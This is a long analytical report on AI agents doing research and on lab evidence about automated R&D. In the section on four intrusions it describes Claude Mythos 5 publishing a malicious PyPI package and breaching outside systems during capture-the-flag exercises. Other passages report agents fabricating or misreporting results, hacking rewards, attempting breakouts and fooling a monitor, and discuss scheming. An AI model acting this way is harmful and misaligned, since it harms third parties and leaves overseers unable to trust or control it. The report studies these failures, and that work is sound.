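The reviewing subagents often noticed the same faults as the human graders. One criticised the hand-picked traits, as Africa did. The other pointed out that six failed signals did not prove that no signal could work, which was Nguyen's main objection. The detector agent therefore had a correct description of its central mistake, but submitted the paper without fixing it.

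None of the 14 self-reviews that Kirgis and colleagues list recommended acceptance. The agents usually responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than redesigning the experiments. For the persona paper, the subagent listed 10 weaknesses in the first draft and 20 in the fourth, while the grade rose only from 3 to 4 out of 10. Africa noticed during the run that the hypotheses were becoming narrower and less interesting as the agent discarded one after another.

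The agents struggled partly because they gave the fatal problems their subagents mentioned about the same weight as the many small ones. They also gave too much weight to praise. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended acceptance all four times it was used, and both agents cited its approval in their final reports.

If language models are better at judging research than at doing it, developers could use the models' judgements as a reward for training models to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but note that they can't tell how accurate the subagents' verdicts were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right every time. An easy check would be to give the subagents the two original papers, along with some that experts consider excellent.

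Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, had similar trouble with criticism. After two pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked it to improve the scaffold so that the agents would not repeat their mistakes. The model gave too much weight to a single run and changed rules throughout the scaffold without fixing the underlying problems.

### Five recurring failures

From the agents' logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five main causes of failure:

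| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what good research requires | They relied on hand-picked or artificial data and treated small negative results as substantial findings. |
| Uncreative responses to problems | They added qualifications or chose a less ambitious claim when they needed a stronger test or a new approach. |
| No return to an earlier stage | They repeated and repaired experiments but never restarted a project. They could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but rarely did so. |
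| Poor awareness of resources | They spent less than half of the model budget. One stopped seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. |
| Drifting from instructions | They cut exploration short and exceeded the page limit. Only one used the paid review service provided. |

The agents seem to have both given up hypotheses too easily and stuck with a weak project for too long, possibly because they treated small tests as decisive. They stopped looking for other methods after a small positive result in the persona run, and for any method at all after small negative results in the detector run. AuditBench's investigator similarly gave too much weight to its first leads.

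The researchers disagree about whether the deeper cause was a lack of creativity, faulty reasoning or the agent sticking to its first approach. The test may also have contributed, because it required a paper and did not let the agent report that it had no answer. Under the same rule, a human researcher might have turned a failed project into a negative-results paper, but would probably have taken more than a day to do so.

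### Successful engineering

The agents did much better at the practical work. They ran hundreds of experiments, managed the rented hardware and wrote code that reproduced the results in their papers. They solved every technical problem except a bug in OpenClaw, which people had to patch. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 12 collaborators before the runs, and 9 of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

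Both graders praised the literature reviews and thought the opening hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The finished papers were less impressive. The persona paper had no charts of results, while the original had 15 figures in its main text. The detector paper cited 36 works, while the original cited 69.

The researchers also found no significant reward hacking. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agents caught every case. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment had behaved much worse, perhaps because they could submit to an automatic scoring server as often as they liked, whereas here a person gave the final grade after reading the whole paper once.

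Even without better judgement, this ability could save researchers a great deal of time. But Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that the remaining human work would limit the gain. They apply Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

p is the share of the original time spent on the part that is sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If engineering takes 60% of a project's time and agents do it 100 times as fast, the project becomes only about 2.5 times as fast.

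### A second model with the opposite budget problem

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw was the problem. They also had another copy of the model review the paper and send the agent back to work whenever the agent stopped early.

GPT-5.6 Sol spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses. By the time it began to test one on a larger scale, it could no longer afford a convincing experiment and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. Like Opus 4.8, which had underspent, it ended up with experiments too small to support its conclusions.

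The second agent improved on the first in one respect, by finding and using a dataset with a real change in population, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative result. Still, Kirgis and colleagues saw no new contribution in its paper, and they give no expert grade for it.

The repeat makes it less likely that the failures come from one model or one scaffold. But it covered only the detector question, and the researchers spent less time adapting Codex than they had on OpenClaw.

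### How much two rejections can show

The 12 collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that was right, both papers would fail 49% of the time (0.7²), so the grades alone do not rule out an agent that succeeds fairly often. The detailed reviews and logs are better evidence, because the same mistakes appear in both projects.

No human researcher attempted either question with six days and the same budget, so the study doesn't show how agents compare with people under equal conditions. The original researchers had months and far more computing power. Most papers that people submit to NeurIPS are also rejected. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents, which left much of their budget unused and were criticised mainly for their choice of experiments. That argument is convincing for these agents, but it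 doesn't show how people would have done under the same limits.

The lack of blind grading may have affected the grades. Africa remarked, in a side note he said he would omit from a real review, that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper. This suggests that he was comparing the agent's paper with his team's, although his published objections don't depend on the comparison. The graders were also co-authors of the evaluation, and Stephan Rabanser, an author of the original detector paper, was on the core team that ran it. Kirgis and colleagues published both reviews so that others could judge them, but withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the question that was still unpublished.

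The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself soon in a runaway process, a view that poor results for the agents would seem to support. The team tried to correct for this by including collaborators who disagreed, running several trials and giving the agents generous budgets. They also added instructions to counter known failures, such as too little exploration.

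The scaffold is harder to rule out as a cause of the failures. Because of the bug in OpenClaw, the patched system had to restart the detector agent's session 14 times and the persona agent's five times, and each restart erased some of the agent's memory. Kirgis and colleagues think this made little difference, because the two agents failed in the same ways despite the different numbers of restarts. Two runs are weak evidence for that, and lost memory is an obvious possible cause of forgotten instructions. An outside expert in the *Nature* report that 虎嗅网 carries also thinks a scaffold with stricter controls would solve some of the problems. Eleven of the 12 collaborators had said beforehand that a better scaffold would or might prevent a failure.

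Better models may also help. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning, only skimmed the literature, and produced much worse papers. With more reasoning, the writing and literature reviews improved, but the five main failures remained.

Both models have since been overtaken. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, using better scaffolds, but no results seem to have appeared yet. Kapoor and Narayanan also want to bring researchers who disagree with them into the core team. The team is trying to get fuller access to Fable 5, which will be difficult to test fairly because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

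## What laboratories report about their own research

Kirgis and colleagues left agents to work on a question alone for six days, but inside AI companies, people direct the agents, correct them and take over when they get stuck. Outsiders see little of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that only direct evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of this evidence, most of which measures how much work agents do or how fast research goes. Anthropic's investigation of why its own models broke into other organisations' computers is closer to this report's subject.

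### How much of the work agents do

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet this definition without choosing its own research questions. OpenAI says that its staff set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

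By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown a great deal. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments reported falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. Agents may therefore be good at finding out why an experiment won't run, which is a different problem from explaining a surprising result.

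OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure counts a small clarification the same as a correction that saved the whole task. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably excludes many of the open questions that agents find hardest.

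The company then sorted the agents' output into six phases of research work defined by Epoch AI, a research organisation: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens. We need to separate forming hypotheses from writing code, but token counts are a poor way to do this. A hypothesis takes one sentence and the program that tests it may take thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it.

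Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* takes a different approach and rates how independently AI does each kind of work. The resulting R&D Automation Index uses a six-level scale, also from Epoch AI. These are its two ends and the two levels that matter most here:

| Level | Division of labour |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI has no part in the work. |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. |
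| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction, and a person supervises. |
| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously. |

Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that reaching AL5 would require an AI to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

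Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky. If the models were too generous by the same amount in both months, the rise would still be real. But people who spend their days supervising agents may describe their work differently, which could also change the ratings.

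Even perfect ratings wouldn't show whether Claude forms hypotheses. A researcher could ask it to find out why a model flatters users, or to test whether a particular dataset causes the flattery. Claude could lead the work in both cases, but in the second the researcher has supplied the hypothesis.

Anthropic's figures on computing power suggest that its safety research relies on agents more than its other research does. In one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that AI directed. AI therefore directed about twice as large a share of the computing in safety work as in AI research and development overall.

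### How much faster research has become

AI can lead a large share of research work while speeding up research only modestly. Suppose the 26% of work Claude now leads used to take 26% of the researchers' time and now takes none. By Amdahl's law, research would be 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any further gain would have to come from work where Claude collaborates.

Anthropic's estimate is also fairly modest. Its August 2026 Risk Report says that AI has made internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A few months earlier, the company had noticed that its models were improving faster than before and attributed this to advances by human researchers, according to a summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

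Other estimates are higher. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He makes the big assumption that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him, and only Claude has checked his mathematics. According to gentic.news, the median respondent in a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff put their output with Claude Mythos Preview at about four times the normal level.

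These numbers can all be roughly right, because a researcher who produces four times as much may still wait just as long for a training run to finish. But staff estimates deserve little weight. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey, from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and criticised its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. The later poll may have had a large enough sample, but a larger sample doesn't make people better at estimating their own output.

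Nobody can observe how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI. Computing power, staff numbers and ideas all changed at the same time. A company could estimate AI's effect by allowing it on a random half of its tasks, though it would have to accept slower progress on the other half.

Outside evaluators with unusual access have not removed the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore can't check how well the evidence supports the conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

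### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has run one test that comes closer to measuring research judgement alone. It compared a model's choice of the next step in a research session with the choice a person had made. According to gentic.news, the best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) and 64% in April 2026 (Mythos Preview). If there were no ties, 50% would mean the model and the researcher chose equally well.

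This is the most relevant figure either company has published on the question, because a model can't do well by writing code quickly. But a research session already has a question and usually a method, and someone who picks sensible next steps can still fail to notice that the whole approach is wrong. The summary says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter and at recognising dead ends. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

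The result also depends on the method used to decide which step was better. Si and colleagues found that experts' ratings of untested ideas were poor predictors of how the ideas turned out. Carrying out both steps and comparing the findings would be more convincing than judging the steps in advance.

### Four intrusions

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

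In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept calling the internet a simulation.

In July, Anthropic described the models' attacks on real targets as closer to operational failures. The models apparently attacked because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It instead attributes the attacks to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

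The researchers changed their minds partly because of experiments on the records of the incidents. They cut a record off at a chosen point, altered what Mythos 5 had just seen, and let the model continue many times:

- Shown the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the record, Mythos 5 judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, its reasoning clearly treated evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.
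- Just before it committed to the PyPI plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of continuations in which it said so from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, as it had without them.
- When one added line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so.
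- A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came last, but only 40% if three of the model's own turns came afterwards.

The second result is hard to reconcile with the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. The last result supports another hypothesis, that a model tends to continue what it is already doing. These are causal experiments, but like the hypotheses A3 tested, they concern what triggers the behaviour in a finished model. They don't show what in training made Mythos 5 react this way.

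### Searching the training data for a cause

Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in particular. Its researchers measured this reasoning in simulated scenarios across models going back to Claude 4, and searched reinforcement learning records for similar behaviour. They did not find a single root cause.

They did find milder versions. In 2% to 4% of training episodes, models recognised a rule and then found reasons not to follow it, most often that the tests wouldn't check. In about 0.025% of its episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its environment was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. Mythos 5 guessed passwords, invented data, and in one case paid with a colleague's credit card.

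This suggests a plausible explanation. Most training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure, and flawed tasks may teach it that any behaviour is acceptable in a simulation. The model correctly believed it was in a simulation during these episodes, but it was mistaken during the incident.

The published figures for four models allow a rough check. The first two columns come from late in training, and the second covers only certain computer and website tasks. The last two columns come from separate simulated tests of behaviour.

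| Model | Episodes with mild biased reasoning | Risky acts excused as simulated | Average biased-reasoning score (1 is best, 10 worst) | Capture-the-flag runs with severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 0.089% | about 5 to 6 | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 0.14% | 4.0 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.21% | 1.7 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 0.022% | 1.6 | 33% |

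Neither rate from training predicts which model behaves worst. Mythos 5 had the fewest episodes of mild biased reasoning but did severe harm far more often than the others. Opus 5 excused risky acts as simulated more often than Mythos 5 did, but was much safer in both tests. Mythos 5's rate had been higher early in training, at 0.65%, so the early episodes might have left a lasting habit. This new hypothesis would need its own test.

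Biased reasoning doesn't fully explain the harm either. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5, yet did severe harm about a quarter as often. Recklessness, greater skill at hacking, or something nobody has measured may explain the rest.

Anthropic also argues that its environments don't directly encourage biased reasoning, since the rate of such reasoning did not increase during reinforcement learning. This is reasonable evidence against a strong, steady reward for it, but an occasional reward could still have preserved a habit that would otherwise have disappeared. The models also trained on different mixtures of tasks, which makes their rates hard to compare.

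### Changing the training

Anthropic's best evidence comes from an experiment on training. The company has a set of environments that teach a model to respect boundaries. In some, researchers make an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle.

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 before its release. It trained the first on a few early environments of this kind. For the second, it left them out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. In Anthropic's tests at the time, the second version was slightly worse aligned, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now thinks that removing the environments was a mistake and that it probably contributed to the misbehaviour.

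To test the effect of such environments, the researchers returned to a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a broader set of them. They then compared it with the released model, which came from the same copy, in 12 simulated scenarios:

| | Average biased-reasoning score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 5.2 | 6 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
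| Version with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

The second half of training reduced biased reasoning by 1.1 points, and the version with more environments reduced it by a further 1.3 points. This comparison is much stronger than one between different generations of models because both versions share the same first half of training, but each version was trained only once.

The experiment also supports a narrower conclusion than Anthropic's account of the mistake. It used a broader set of environments than the few the company had removed, so it doesn't show how much difference those would have made. It doesn't show where the biased reasoning came from either. Further training on secure code reversed emergent misalignment, but that doesn't mean a lack of secure code had caused it. The new environments may likewise suppress a habit that something else caused.

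Anthropic could test where the biased reasoning comes from by removing the flawed computer tasks, repeating the training from the same starting point and checking whether it decreases. It has since fixed or removed many flawed training environments, but it expanded its alignment training over the same period, so the better behaviour of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could come from either change or from something else.

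Anthropic suspects that attempts to break out of a restricted environment have a different cause, with models that learn reward hacking in flawed environments going on to ignore other boundaries. Its researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. This version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did so in any run.

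Reward hacking in training can therefore lead to such an attack. But Mythos 5 was among the eight models that never did it, so the experiment doesn't explain what was unusual about Mythos 5. In the ordinary breakout tests, Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs. Anthropic calls it the worst model on this test, although the published rate for the older Sonnet 4.6 is 70%.

### The part that models played

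Claude did much of the work in this inquiry, mostly as a tool. For the widest search, an automatic filter reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. An AI agent's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set containing the fourth incident. Models also played the part of the outside world in the simulations, classified Mythos 5's reasoning and scored it for bias. The hypotheses about training appear as the researchers' own. The inquiry is therefore good evidence that models can help with a search far too large for people, but it provides little evidence about whether they could have directed the inquiry.

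The researchers could not check every classification by hand. They trust comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions equally. This reasoning fails if the text being graded sways the grader more in one condition than in another. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems had this problem. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not, because mentions of a simulation in the reasoning led it to classify the actions as permitted.

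Mythos 5's accounts of its own behaviour were also unreliable. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as private, and 13% otherwise. When they asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. A newer model, Mythos 5.1, acknowledged the bias in the same records more readily, though it was commenting on another model's actions.

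Anthropic chose and ran the main tests of the incidents and interpreted the results, and it has an interest in finding that its newer models are safer. But it also withdrew its own earlier explanation and admitted a mistake in training. It has published the full Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to further transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. Outside researchers can use the published transcript to challenge Anthropic's interpretation of what Mythos 5 did. To repeat the training experiment, they would also need the model from midway through training and the environments that Anthropic added.

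## Whether people can check automated explanations

Readers of an automated research paper often have only the paper, whereas outsiders studying the Mythos 5 incident have the full transcript. Several studies have therefore gone through agents' logs, code and result files to see what the papers leave out. A harder problem is that people sometimes can't tell whether a conclusion is right even when the record is complete.

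### Faults that a finished paper hides

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, for four kinds of bad practice. They invented a task that neither system could have seen in training, which was to work out the hidden rule that decides which sequences of coloured shapes are acceptable.

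| Possible fault | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | The system picked 4 of 20 datasets without being told how hard they were. | Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of 945 selections. The AI Scientist-v2 chose from the easiest of five levels 47% of the time if it could see the best earlier scores, and 18% if it could not. |
| Using test data in training | The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest system could not score above 80% or 70%. | Neither system used the test data. Both sometimes invented a dataset, or used only part of the one supplied, and did not mention this in the paper. |
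| Picking a flattering measure | The researchers supplied two equally good measures and added errors that lowered one of them. | The systems did not favour the higher score, but their choices were arbitrary and could depend on which measure came first. |
| Reporting only lucky results | The researchers swapped the test scores of five experiments, so that the worst in training looked best on the test. | Both systems preferred experiments with high test scores, even when the other results were weak. |

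Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect these faults. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, barely above chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. No human reviewers took this test, but they couldn't detect a discarded dataset from a paper that doesn't mention it either. Workshop reviewers scored one paper by The AI Scientist-v2 above the acceptance threshold, although some of its test examples were in the training data.

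Other groups are automating this kind of audit. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a system that searches the code for invented datasets and settings, then runs the code to check whether it achieves the claimed performance. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) applies a similar approach to research on what happens inside models.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Newer agents also write papers that don't match their work. Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) had nine agents each write follow-up studies to 15 recent papers in the physical and computational sciences. GPT-6 Astra judged the studies with access to all the files. Of the 135 studies, 114 failed at least one integrity check, such as whether the reported numbers come from recorded results or whether the code does what the paper describes. Eleven of Astra's own 15 studies passed every check, as did 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's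 and 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six agents' studies passed, even when the researchers required only 90% of the checks.

The judge was therefore the same model as the most successful agent. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers. It ranked the developers in the same order, which counts against simple favouritism. But it passed twice as many papers, so the failure rate depends on which model judges them.

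Alfaqeeh and colleagues also hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported 0.1000 as the result for one of its models. That value appeared 24 times in the files, and the closest match was a configuration setting. A program that only searched the files for each reported number would have accepted between 87% and 95% of these errors.

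This kind of error is especially dangerous in training explanations because they usually rest on a comparison between two runs. A number from the wrong run can suggest a false effect or hide a real one.

The researchers built a stricter checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. To rule out coincidence, it also tries nearby values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 for 0.8749, and the true value has to match better than all of them. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it approved. But it approved only about a quarter of all the numbers, so a person would still have to check the rest, most of which were also correct.

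Some agents invent results. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that 77% of the papers by one agent, Kimi Code, did not match its files, and 72% contained false references. Codex often described its papers as pilot studies, so they contained fewer false claims but little evidence. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) mentions an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none of the results had passed verification.

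None of these studies audited human papers in the same way, but human papers would not have a perfect record. The survey cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies of language models, in which none of the studies that could be run was fully reproducible. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automatic check of about 250,000 statistical results in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers.

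### Evidence that does not change the conclusion

An agent can report every number correctly and still draw a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas of science, mostly chemistry and materials research. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS. A language model labelled the steps in the agents' logs as hypotheses, tests, evidence or changes of belief, and recorded which steps drew on which.

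| Pattern | Share of logs |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and then ignored it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| It changed its mind because a test refuted a belief | 26% |
| It used several independent tests on one hypothesis | 7% |

These rates need some caution, because a long run that ignored one result may count the same as one that ignored every result, and because the labelling model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models under study. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine tasks (82%), where a result may not need any comment, but the rate was still 60% in tasks that required them to test hypotheses. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that tests of outcomes cannot detect such failures, because an agent can reach the right answer by poor reasoning.

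A more direct method is to change the evidence and see whether the conclusion changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the data that supported the correct answer to a problem. Claude agents often noticed this but gave the original answer anyway, and still earned 77% of the credit. When the paper reversed the evidence, agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. The agents that kept it were apparently relying on memory or expectation. An agent that expects a persona to explain emergent misalignment could similarly report that explanation whatever its ablation showed.

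Agents can also vary in how careful they are within a single run. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes agents looking for a way to identify particles from the timing of detector signals. Four of 15 defended their work with physics that contradicted their own data. In one run, the agent correctly rejected a false claim that the researchers had planted, then defended its own choice with three claims that its tables refuted. A reviewer who saw only the agent's rejection of the planted claim might have trusted its defence of its own choice.

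*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that people don't naturally ask what would prove them wrong either, and that scientists learn to do so through training. The fair comparison is therefore with trained researchers, but none of these studies measured how often those researchers ignore evidence on the same tasks.

### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

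In July 2026, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, proposed a way to make an agent's changes of mind visible. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol is a set of tools and a permanent register. The agent runs experiments as usual, but it also has to do the following:

1. It registers each hypothesis with a prediction that a test could check and a probability that the hypothesis is true.
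2. It attaches each new piece of evidence and states a new probability, with a reason. A computed result can change the probability only if the agent certifies that the result is trustworthy.
3. It can declare a hypothesis supported at a probability of 0.8 or more and refuted at 0.2 or less. If it can't test a hypothesis further, it shelves it and explains why.
4. It can refine or merge hypotheses only after they have some evidence or a verdict.

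In one case, a hypothesis fell from 0.35 to 0.16 after a single piece of evidence. Bayes' rule shows what this change implies:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

The odds fell from 0.54 to 0.19. This is justified if the evidence was about 2.8 times as likely with the hypothesis false as with it true. The agent does not calculate this figure, but a reviewer with the register can look up the evidence and decide whether it was that strong.

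Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on three questions about which crystal structures a fixed simulation model prefers, and why. On one question, they compared an agent using the protocol with a planning agent, running each three times. Both agents used GPT-5.5 and had the same research tools. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and never recorded a change of belief. The agent using the protocol followed evidence with a change of belief 78% of the time. Part of this difference arises because only the agent using the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs. The researchers don't report whether the protocol made the agent's conclusions more accurate.

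The register showed that the agent ended up supporting every hypothesis it had initially given a probability above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have judged these hypotheses well from the start, or may not have tested them severely enough. The agent also certified its own evidence, and they suggest that an independent auditor could do this instead.

How well the protocol works also depends on the model's ability. GPT-5.5 produced an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and settled all of them, while the older GPT-4.1 produced 4.0. In one run, GPT-4.1 registered three hypotheses and ran its computations, but never connected the results to any of the hypotheses.

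An agent studying emergent misalignment could use the same procedure to register the persona and overlap explanations, along with what each predicts for the classroom control.

### When human judgement is the only check

Reviewers can compare a paper with its files, but some conclusions depend on judgements that no file can settle. The UK AI Security Institute's *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that this makes automated safety research dangerous even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The argument has four premises:

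1. A developer that hands safety research to agents will eventually need an overall estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own objective.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because it would be too dangerous to put the model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers must instead decide how much indirect evidence shows, such as the results of honesty tests, and combine it. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements.
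3. Mistakes in AI research will be harder to spot than mistakes in human research.
4. Later work usually corrects scientific errors, but here the correction may come only after the developer has released a dangerous model.

The evidence for the second premise is fairly strong. Si and colleagues found that experts' ratings of untested ideas poorly predicted how those ideas turned out, and safety researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. But expert judgement can also work well. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the two researchers who graded the agents identified specific errors, such as treating the failure of six signals as proof that no signal could work.

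The third premise is less certain. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval removes only the errors people notice. They also point to current models' behaviour on very hard tasks. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. However, Kirgis and colleagues expected their agents to exaggerate, but the agents gave up their initial, more marketable claims for negative results. This evidence comes from only two projects, and the agents had instructions to check their subagents' work.

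Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the purpose of the test to the model being tested. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. But most of the faults in the audits are familiar, such as small samples, unmentioned changes to the data and numbers from the wrong run. People know how to look for these, although they may not have time. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote up 1,601 methods, which is already too many for people to review carefully.

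The fourth premise is convincing for scheming but applies less to most training explanations. If an agent wrongly explains why a small model flatters users, another researcher can change the supposed cause, retrain the model and find the mistake at little expense. The mistake becomes dangerous when a developer applies the explanation to a more capable model that they can't test safely. Anthropic corrected its explanation of the four intrusions, but only after its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

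Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make agents reliable at these judgements, and neither is ready. One is to train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, predicting their results won't help. Researchers also can't check whether the skill has carried over unless they can judge the harder task.

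The other approach is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise work they couldn't judge alone. In a debate between two models, for instance, a person might have to judge only one disputed point instead of a whole argument. Some of these smaller questions would still be hard to judge. Existing methods also have no good way to combine answers that share sources of error.

One of the paper's proposed experiments would measure how serious the problem is. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with the help of AI.

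### Why shared errors matter

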